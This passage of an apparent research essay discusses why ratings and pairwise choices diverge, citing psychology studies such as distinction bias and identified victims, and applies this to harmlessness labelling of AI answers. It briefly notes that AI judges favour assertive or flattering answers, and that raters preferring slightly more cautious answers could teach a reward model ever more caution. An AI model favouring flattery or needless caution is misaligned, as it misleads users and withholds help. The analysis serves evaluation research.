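Comparison adds the most weight to attributes that raters find hard to judge in isolation. Hsee and colleagues cite studies of teaching in which students gave high ratings to slick lecturers who said little of substance. Marsh (1984) suggested that students can recognise an expressive lecturer without a comparison, but have no clear standard for how much material a lecture should cover. He predicted that students who compared lectures would pay more attention to content. On this view, polish should matter more in absolute ratings than in pairwise choices.

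Tripathi and colleagues found the opposite with AI judges, whose choices followed an assertive or flattering style far more often than their scores did. The two results are compatible if the lecture content was hard to judge alone and the formatting of the AI answers was easy. A judge can tell whether an answer has three paragraphs without seeing another answer, so comparison could not help with that and could only draw attention to the style.

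For harmlessness, evaluability therefore predicts that the effect of format depends on the type of harm. Raters should give more weight to a missing warning, an unusually high dose or an extra step in a dangerous procedure when they can see another answer without that problem. They should react to a slur or an open threat in much the same way in either format. The theory also predicts that good written standards will make scores behave more like choices. If a guideline lists dangerous doses, seeing a second answer should change raters' judgment less. The severity levels in PKU-SafeRLHF might have this effect, but the researchers did not test for it.

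### Judging a case against its own kind

Category normalization explains why people give a larger award for an injury when they judge it after a fraud case than when they judge it alone. The punitive damages study established only a shift, but a related study found a strict reversal. Hsee and colleagues describe how Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade asked people about multiple myeloma, a bone marrow cancer, among the elderly, and about fishing with cyanide around coral reefs. When people considered one problem at a time, they rated the fishing as more important and expected more satisfaction from contributing to stop it. When they saw both, they put the disease first on both questions.

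Hsee and colleagues treat category normalization as a special case of evaluability. People can't easily say how important a disease is in absolute terms, but they can tell that it is rather minor compared with other human health problems, and that cyanide fishing is serious compared with other environmental problems. The category supplies the reference point that the judge would otherwise lack. However, a second charity of the same kind is enough to change the order under evaluability, whereas under category normalization the second case has to come from another category.

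Normalization fails to explain most of the cases in the table because the two drug prices, the two plots of toxic land and the two settlements are each pairs within a single category. For the job candidates, it predicts the wrong result. An employer who judged a woman against other women, whom she expected to be weak at arithmetic, should have been impressed by a score of 10. But employers who saw only one candidate tended to favour the man with 9. They were estimating how much a worker would earn them, so they had little reason to grade candidates against their own group.

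If normalization applies to AI answers, ratings and choices should agree about two answers to the same prompt, because these usually involve the same kind of harm. They should conflict when a rater compares answers about different harms, such as fraud and violence.

### Quick feeling and slower reflection

Dual-process theories distinguish fast, intuitive judgment from slower reasoning. Paharia and colleagues expected separate evaluation to favour intuition and joint evaluation to favour reasoning. They predicted that people would excuse a company that acted through another when they judged it alone, but would excuse it less or not at all when they could compare cases. They point out that few people would argue that a mobster is less to blame for a murder because he used a hit man.

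They use a theory by Jones (1991) to explain why directness should affect intuition. He called an ethical problem morally intense if, among other things, its consequences are large, likely or soon, or its victims are close to the person deciding. Intense problems are more vivid and arouse more emotion. A company that raises the price itself seems closer to the patients than one that sells the drug to another company, so the direct act should provoke a stronger reaction.

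But Jones's list also includes the size of the harm. Because the sale led to a much higher price, it should have been more morally intense. The theory doesn't explain why directness matters more when people see one case and harm matters more when they see two. Evaluability explains this without appeal to emotion.

The compact-disc changers are a problem for the dual-process account, because information about distortion removed the reversal even though there was no obvious emotion for it to calm. The train dilemmas are also a problem, because instructions to reflect made people more likely to distinguish the two cases, while comparing the cases made them less likely to. The AI judges also gave different verdicts in the two formats, which can be explained without attributing anger to them.

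A narrower version of the account may still be right about some harms. It predicts that graphic or insulting language will lower an answer's harmlessness score most when raters see the answer alone, and that raters will pay more attention to practical danger when they compare answers. Evaluability predicts something similar, since an insult is easy to judge alone and a dangerous detail may not be. Testing raters under time pressure could distinguish the two explanations. If reflection explains the difference, raters with only a few seconds per pair should mostly choose the answer they would have rated higher separately. If the extra information from seeing both answers explains it, they should still notice that one contains a step the other lacks, provided they have time to read both.

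### The visible difference

None of the four explanations covers every case, but in most cases, people who see two options together give more weight to whatever attribute visibly differs between them. *Salience* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2021) reviews a broader economics literature based on the similar idea that a stimulus attracts attention when it contrasts strongly with its surroundings, which can distract people from their goals.

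In the coal plant case, one option increased pollution by 25 percent and the other by 75 percent, and people turned against the company that sold its plant. In the neighbour case, the two settlements differed by $100 for the participant, and people gave more weight to money and less to equality. The job candidates differed in their test scores. The same focus on the difference between options therefore led people to condemn greater harm in one study and to accept receiving less than a neighbour in another.

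For AI answers, the visible difference is often length or style. Clinicians tended to choose longer answers. Elhassan and colleagues also report that clinicians' preference for a model correlated with its accuracy score at 0.62 among shorter answers but only 0.01 among longer ones. For harmlessness, the correlation was 0.25 among shorter answers and −0.14 among longer ones. The data cover only a dozen models, and longer answers may have been more common on harder questions, so length itself may not be responsible.

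Bansal and colleagues found no preference for longer answers. The answers people chose and those they rejected both averaged 49.5 words, and scores did not rise with length. Alpaca's answers were all short because the researchers had capped them at 128 tokens (words or parts of words), so differences in length may rarely have been noticeable. This result supports the regularity only weakly, but it is evidence against the idea that people always prefer longer answers in pairwise comparisons.

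Simple algebra accounts for part of the pattern without any change in what people value. Suppose that a rater compares answers by harm and polish:

c(A,B) = w₁ × (difference in harmlessness) + w₂ × (difference in polish).

If the two answers are equally harmful, the first term is zero and the more polished answer wins, even if w₂ is tiny. Separate scores often don't show this difference in polish. Suppose a rater values one answer at 5.0 points and a more polished one at 5.2. On a scale of whole numbers both get a 5, but the more polished one wins a direct comparison, even though the rater uses the same standard both times.

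A broken tie is therefore poor evidence of a second moral standard. Elhassan and colleagues report that in 19.8 percent of comparisons the chosen answer had no advantage on any of the safety criteria they examined. Either something other than safety decided those choices, or the difference in safety was too small to show on the five-point scale. Comparison can also produce ties where ratings had a winner, and noise can cause changes in either direction. In the Alpaca study, 27.5 percent of pairs tied on ratings but had a winner in the ranking task, while 17.5 percent had a winner on ratings but tied in the ranking task.

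Strict reversals need more than this, because fixed weights with no noise would give the same order in both formats. Either a weight has to change between formats, or the rater has to perceive an attribute differently once she can compare it across cases. We can predict from the visible difference which attribute is likely to gain influence, but that doesn't explain how it does so.

The train dilemmas are an exception to this regularity. The number of deaths differed visibly, yet few people moved towards the act that saved more lives. Some may have noticed the similarity between the two acts more than the difference in their outcomes. The regularity is also weak because a researcher can always find some visible difference after learning which option won. To avoid this, she could have people who aren't making a moral judgment list how two answers differ, then predict from their lists which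 attributes will gain weight when others choose between the answers.

### One rater and two formats

Most of the experiments compared different groups, so they show how averages change but little about any one person. The settlements are an exception because, if the two groups were alike, the percentages imply that at least 46 percent of people would have reversed their preference. The average scores for the drug sale don't allow such an estimate, because a small change in many people and a large change in a few could produce the same averages.

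People who judge many cases also differ from people who judge one. Hsee and colleagues cite a study by Frederick and Fischhoff (1998), who found that people responded much more to the size of a public good when they valued several goods of different sizes than when each person valued only one. Professional raters are more like the people who valued several. In the Alpaca study, 13 workers gave 4,000 ratings, or about 300 each. After the first few dozen, a worker probably has an idea of what a good answer looks like and no longer needs a second answer beside the first to judge it.

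Experience of this kind should bring ratings and choices closer together, though seeing several settlements one after another did not prevent a reversal. Experience with one kind of case also may not help with another. A worker who has rated 300 answers about fraud has learned how bad fraud answers get, but not how they compare with answers about violence.

Memory is a different problem when the same person uses both formats. If she remembers her scores, she may choose the answer with the higher one to be consistent, as people seem to do when they judge two train dilemmas in sequence. A study that uses the same raters for both formats can therefore find too little conflict, while a study that gives each participant only one case may find more than experienced raters would show. As a precaution, human annotators in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) never judged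 two pairs from the same question in a row. A comparison of formats would probably need a longer gap between related judgments, and the order of the two formats should vary between raters.

A researcher can ask an AI judge for each score and each choice in a new conversation, so the judge cannot remember its earlier answers. Bansal and colleagues found that GPT-4's ratings and choices disagreed 50 percent of the time, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's 58 percent, counting ties. Each model gave both kinds of answer, so a difference between groups of raters cannot explain the disagreement. Random variation still could, and both figures include judgments about things other than harm.

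The experiments on people give good reason to expect that a rater's harmlessness scores will sometimes conflict with the same rater's choices, but they don't show how often. The clinician data come closest to an estimate, with opposite verdicts in 4 percent of comparisons, but the clinicians were asked a different question in each format and probably scored the answers side by side.

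## Whether side-by-side judgment is better judgment

When a rater's harmlessness scores conflict with her choices, a developer has to decide which to use. Several psychologists who study judgment reversals would favour the choices. Paharia and colleagues, for example, regard joint evaluation as more reflective. The argument for joint evaluation is that a second option supplies missing information, that people stand by their joint judgment once they have seen both options, and that comparison reduces known biases.

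### Information, endorsement and bias

The best reason to compare options is that people who see only one may lack information they need to judge it. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) describes two packages of baseball cards, one with ten valuable cards and the other with ten valuable cards and three less valuable ones. People tend to value the smaller package more when they see only one package, and the larger package more when they see both. The three extra cards leave nobody worse off, so people judge better when they can compare.

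But one extra option provides far less than full information. A donor who sees two charities learns how they compare with each other, but nothing about the hundreds she hasn't seen. If the second charity is unusually good, an ordinary one will look poor beside it. She might learn more from a sentence about what charities usually achieve, much as the market range helped people judge a compact-disc changer on its own.

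Defenders of comparison can answer that someone who judges a single case also makes a comparison. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, point out that a person who sees one case measures it against zero or against a norm she already has in mind. That norm may be less typical than a second case would be, and nobody else can inspect it. This is a good reason to give people an explicit point of comparison, though it doesn't show that another case is the right one to use.

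The claim that people endorse their side-by-side judgments is hard to test. Someone who prefers the fuller dictionary when she sees both will naturally say her preference is right if she is asked while still looking at both. Someone who saw only one dictionary might be equally happy with the price she gave. The punitive damages experiment did not test endorsement, and Kelman doubted that coherence between categories was an improvement. In a fairer test, people would learn how others judge the cases alone and together, then say which judgment an organisation should act on. They would answer again a week later, without the cases in front of them.

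Some reasons that emerge from a comparison still matter when a person returns to a single case. A shopper who has learned that the larger dinnerware set contains everything in the smaller one will still know this next week, and will presumably still want the larger set. Other reasons stop mattering once the comparison ends. Hsee and Zhang describe a man who compared two equally expensive pairs of speakers in a shop and bought the ugly pair because it sounded slightly better. At home, their appearance annoyed him so much that he moved them to the basement. He had endorsed his choice in the shop, but the difference in sound meant little when he had no other pair to listen to.

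Comparison improved decisions in the hiring experiment, but it has introduced errors elsewhere, as when AI judges preferred assertive answers that followed the rules no better than the alternatives. It can also make each person more consistent while polarizing the group, as the train dilemmas suggest. The best reply is that every method has biases, so one should choose the method whose errors do the least damage in the task at hand. That is sensible, but accepting it means giving up the claim that joint evaluation is better in general.

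### Ignored attributes and inflated ones

Sunstein (2018) argues in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* that neither mode of evaluation is reliable. In separate evaluation, people may disregard an important attribute because they can't assess it. In joint evaluation they can assess it, but may then give it too much weight. According to Sunstein, this can happen because the attribute hardly affects people's experience, or because the contrast between the options distorts their judgment. For example, a shopper may pay extra for a sharper television picture and never notice the sharpness at home.

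Whoever arranges the choice can exploit either weakness. A bookseller with a thin dictionary in perfect condition does best to show it alone. A manufacturer whose product beats a rival's by a small margin on some measurement does best to display the two together. Neither has to say anything false. Similarly, a developer that wanted its model to look harmless could have raters score each answer alone if the model usually left out warnings, or could show its answers beside those of a worse model.

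Sunstein concludes that the choice between joint and separate evaluation should depend on the goal, such as serving consumers, preventing discrimination or deterring wrongdoing. He thinks global evaluation, which covers a much wider range of options, would be far better in the right circumstances but is often not feasible.

Both modes can fail, but not necessarily equally often. Where researchers have had an independent standard, the better mode has varied with the task. Joint evaluation did better with the baseball cards, the job candidates and most of Landesberg's pairs of AI answers, while separate evaluation did better with simple formatting rules. Nobody appears to have run a comparable test for judgments of harm.

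### Distinction bias

Hsee and Zhang offer the clearest evidence that comparison can inflate a difference. They start from the fact that people usually choose by comparing options but then live with only one of them. Let J(x) be how good an amount x seems to someone comparing several amounts, and S(x) how good it seems to someone who has only that amount. People overpredict the effect of moving from x₁ to x₂ if

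|J(x₂) − J(x₁)| > |S(x₂) − S(x₁)|.

This overprediction is called distinction bias. Hsee and Zhang expect it when both amounts are on the same side of a reference point, because a person who sees only one amount can usually tell whether it is good or bad but not how good or bad. They expect little or no bias when one amount is a gain and the other a loss.

In their first study, 249 students imagined they had written a book of poems and were selling it on campus. One group saw four possible sales figures together and predicted how happy they would be with each, on a scale from 1 to 9. The other four groups each saw one figure.

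| Copies sold | Happiness, all four figures in view | Happiness, one figure in view |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Raising sales from 80 copies to 240 added 5.20 points for students who could compare sales figures and 0.72 for those who couldn't. Going from no copies to 80 added 1.68 points for the first group and 4.96 for the second, so comparison also made people underestimate the difference between failure and modest success. When Hsee and Zhang replaced the sales figures with a professor's grades for the book, the two groups gave almost the same answers, because students already know how good a B is.

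Part of the gap may come from how people use a rating scale. Someone who rates four outcomes on one scale has a reason to spread them out, whatever she expects to feel. A later experiment avoided this problem by asking for a choice and then measuring what people felt. It involved 243 Chinese students and two options: writing about a personal failure while eating a 15-gram chocolate, or writing about a personal success while eating a 5-gram one. Of those who saw both options, 65 percent chose the failure and the larger chocolate. The proportion was the same when they chose for another student who would never learn of the alternative.

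Students who were assigned one option rated their experience from −4 to 4. The average was −0.71 for the failure with the larger chocolate and 2.41 for the success with the smaller one. The larger chocolate gave no more pleasure than the smaller one. Most choosers had therefore picked the worse experience, apparently because they could see the difference in size. In another group, 66 percent predicted that the failure with the larger chocolate would make people happier, which suggests that the choosers weren't simply putting chocolate ahead of happiness.

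In *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated two of the original experiments. FORRT's *Distinction Bias* records the outcome as mixed, although the result for the book of poems was replicated.

Hsee and Zhang make a distinction that counts against quickly concluding that raters who compare AI answers exaggerate small differences in harm. An internal inconsistency is a change of preference caused by something that should not matter. A substantive inconsistency is a failure to choose what is best. Ordinary judgment reversals are internal, whereas the students in the chocolate study made a substantive mistake, because their own experience showed which option was better. Nobody later experiences which of two companies behaved worse, so a reversal in moral judgment normally shows only an internal inconsistency.

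Separate evaluation can't simply take the place of experience. The chocolate was meant to be enjoyed, so a difference in size that nobody enjoyed didn't matter, but a difference in harm can matter even if nobody notices it. If one group reads about a dangerous dose and another reads about a dose twice as large, the two groups may be equally alarmed, even though the larger dose is more likely to kill. Similar scores in separate evaluation therefore don't prove that comparison has exaggerated the difference.

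A closer analogue would be to ask the rater whether the difference is worth acting on. After choosing the less harmful of two answers, she could say whether she would object if the developer used the other one. If she often wouldn't, her choices would overstate the moral importance of the differences. For medical or safety advice, researchers could also compare raters' judgments with what happens to people who follow the advice. This would test the raters' view of the danger but wouldn't settle how much danger is acceptable.

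### One child or several

People who compare two cases can remove an inconsistency between their judgments by revising either one. For example, some studies of charitable appeals have found that people give more to a single child with a name and a photograph than to a group of children in the same need. Seeing both appeals might lead people to give more to the group, or less to the child.

Kogut and Ritov tested this with real money in *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations* (2005). They paid 185 students in Jerusalem 20 shekels each for an unrelated task, then invited them to donate. A drug costing 1.5 million shekels could save either one sick child or seven, each identified by name, age and picture. The table shows the average gifts in shekels.

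| What students saw | To the one child | To the seven children | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One appeal | 9.50 | 5.60 | 9.50 or 5.60 |
| Both appeals, free to give to both | 2.45 | 3.04 | 5.49 |
| Both appeals, free to give to only one | 2.29 | 5.29 | 7.58 |

The order clearly reversed only when students had to choose one appeal. According to the paper, 43 of the 62 students in that group chose the seven children, but its table implies only about 28 gave them money.

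When students divided their money between two appeals, gifts to the single child were bound to fall, so total giving is more informative. Students who saw both appeals gave less in total than those who saw only the single child's appeal (p = .01), although everyone had received the same 20 shekels. The comparison removed the preference for the single child by lowering gifts to that child, without raising gifts to the seven children.

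Smaller gifts don't necessarily do less good. A shekel given to the group helped seven times as many children as a shekel given to the single child. If we multiply each gift by the number of children it could help, the appeal for one child scores 9.5, the appeal for seven scores 39.2 and the choice between them scores 39.3. By this crude measure, replacing the single child's appeal with a choice would do far more good, but replacing the group's appeal with a choice would make almost no difference.

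In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) avoided the problem of shared money. They gave 159 people on an American campus $5 each and asked for donations to Save the Children. People who read only about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, gave an average of $2.38. Those who read only statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. Those who read both gave $1.43, although they were asked to give only to Rokia. Because they couldn't give separately to the other victims, the experiment can't show whether comparison would have increased gifts to those victims.

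In another experiment, Small and colleagues told people about research on sympathy for single victims. This made giving more consistent but less generous, because the average gift to Rokia fell from $2.83 to $1.36 while the average gift to the unnamed victims barely changed, from $1.17 to $1.26.

Small and colleagues argue that there is no correct value of a life, so we can't say that people give too much to Rokia or too little to the others. The bias is only that they care inconsistently. They add that an appeal for one child may send money to the wrong place and still raise more than any other appeal, so removing the inconsistency could leave everyone worse off.

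Deliberation can also increase help. Small and colleagues cite a study by Skitka and co-authors in which people judged whether AIDS patients deserved subsidised drugs. Liberals who were distracted by a second task gave less help to patients they blamed for their illness than to other patients, while those who weren't distracted helped both groups equally. Deliberation may therefore reduce help when sympathy comes easily and increase it when sympathy is weak.

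The preference for a single victim may be small or absent. In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated an experiment from Kogut and Ritov's other 2005 paper, *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, with 2,003 American participants and found no extra willingness to help a single identified child. They also cite a failed replication of the work by Small and colleagues, and a reanalysis of earlier studies that put the average correlation at .002 after correcting for publication bias. In *Influence of identifiability and singularity in moral decision making*, identifying a single person who needed a vaccine had no effect or a negative one in two of three experiments. Majumder and colleagues didn't test joint evaluation, so the evidence that comparison reduces donations still comes only from the original samples.

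Harmlessness labels could also become more consistent without becoming better. If raters judge one dangerous answer harshly and miss the danger in another, comparing the two might make them stricter about the second or more lenient about the first. Scores and choices would agree more in either case, so a developer would have to check which judgments had changed and whether there was a good reason for the change.

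### Matching the judgment to its use

Hsee and Zhang's remedy for distinction bias is to evaluate options in the same mode, joint or separate, in which one will use them. They suggest that the man buying speakers should have listened to one pair, written down his impression, taken a break and then listened to the other pair in a different room. A woman buying a dress for a party should compare dresses, because the guests will be comparing them too. Hsee and Zhang did not test this advice.

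Hsee and Zhang argue that an agent who chooses for someone else, such as a lawyer or a policymaker, may choose badly even if she means well and has the same tastes as that person, because she usually compares several options while the other person gets only one. Their paper doesn't discuss AI, but raters and users are in a similar situation, since raters compare answers and a user usually reads only one. By this reasoning, raters should judge each answer alone.

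However, developers use the labels to select answers, and a comparison is the natural label for that. The matching principle therefore supports separate judgment if "use" means the user's reading, but side-by-side judgment if it means the developer's selection.

Hsee and Zhang allow an exception for a college admissions officer who wants the students with the greatest academic potential. She should compare applicants, because she is trying to identify ability and not to predict an experience. Harm is more like academic potential than like the sound of speakers. A user's experience is a good guide to whether an answer is insulting or confusing, and raters can best imagine that experience by reading the answer alone. But a user who sees only one answer may not realise that it lacks a warning, which is a reason for the rater to compare answers for her.

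Raters need to judge each answer by itself to enforce an absolute limit. If a system must never help anyone build a weapon, for example, the less harmful of two answers may still break that rule. Raters who see only one answer can still compare it with examples in their guidelines. These can describe answers just above and just below the limit, taken from several kinds of harm, so that every rater has the same points of reference.

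Hsee and Zhang cite an observation by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler that consumers judge the fairness of one event at a time, while theorists study fairness by comparing scenarios. The theorists may therefore emphasise factors that stand out in comparison but hardly affect consumers' judgments. People who write harm guidelines also work by comparing examples, so they face the same risk. They could check their rules by having people apply them to single answers, and then ask whether any factor those people overlooked matters for safety.

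Comparison is more useful when the developer already knows that each answer is acceptable and needs to know which is better, since separate scores often tie. The main danger is distinction bias. If raters regularly prefer the slightly more cautious of two safe answers, a reward model could learn to favour ever more caution without making anyone safer. Raters should be able to declare a tie or say that a difference is trivial.

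Comparing answers may also reveal that one of them is unacceptable. A rater who notices a dangerous omission then should be able to reopen the earlier verdict, as the BeaverTails workers could by flagging it. If every answer breaks the limit, the label should record that the preferred answer also failed.

### Preferences made on the spot

If we ask which mode is more accurate, we assume that raters already have a moral standard for it to reveal. Psychologists including Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic have argued that people often have no ready-made preference and construct one when asked, drawing on whatever the question and the options bring to mind. If moral judgments work this way, a rater constructs one judgment when she scores a case and another when she chooses between two, and neither is a distorted report of an earlier opinion.

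The order effects among philosophers who judged the train dilemmas support this view. But participants in the Texas study largely agreed about punishment, and the clinicians' choices mostly matched their scores, so people do not construct every judgment afresh from accidental details. Construction probably matters most when the options are close, the attributes are unfamiliar or several values conflict.

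Giving raters better reference points would help test the two views. If raters have a prior standard that separate evaluation obscures, the information should bring their scores into line with their choices. Providing the market range did so for compact-disc changers but not for microwave ovens, where choosing and rating may have led people to construct different preferences. No one appears to have run this test on judgments of harmlessness.

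*Behavioral welfare economics* asks whether policymakers can still treat individual preferences as sovereign given behavioural research, and argues for a degree of humility. Humility is a good reason not to dismiss what people want, but it can't settle a conflict between two preferences held by the same person, because following either one means overriding the other.

A judgment that a rater constructs only when asked can still be better or worse informed. A rater who knows that a dose is lethal is in a better position to judge than one who doesn't. A judgment also has more in its favour if the rater can give reasons for it and would reach it again beside a different answer. If the format helps to create the preference, a developer can't claim that its labels merely record what raters value, because its choice of format has shaped the standard they apply.
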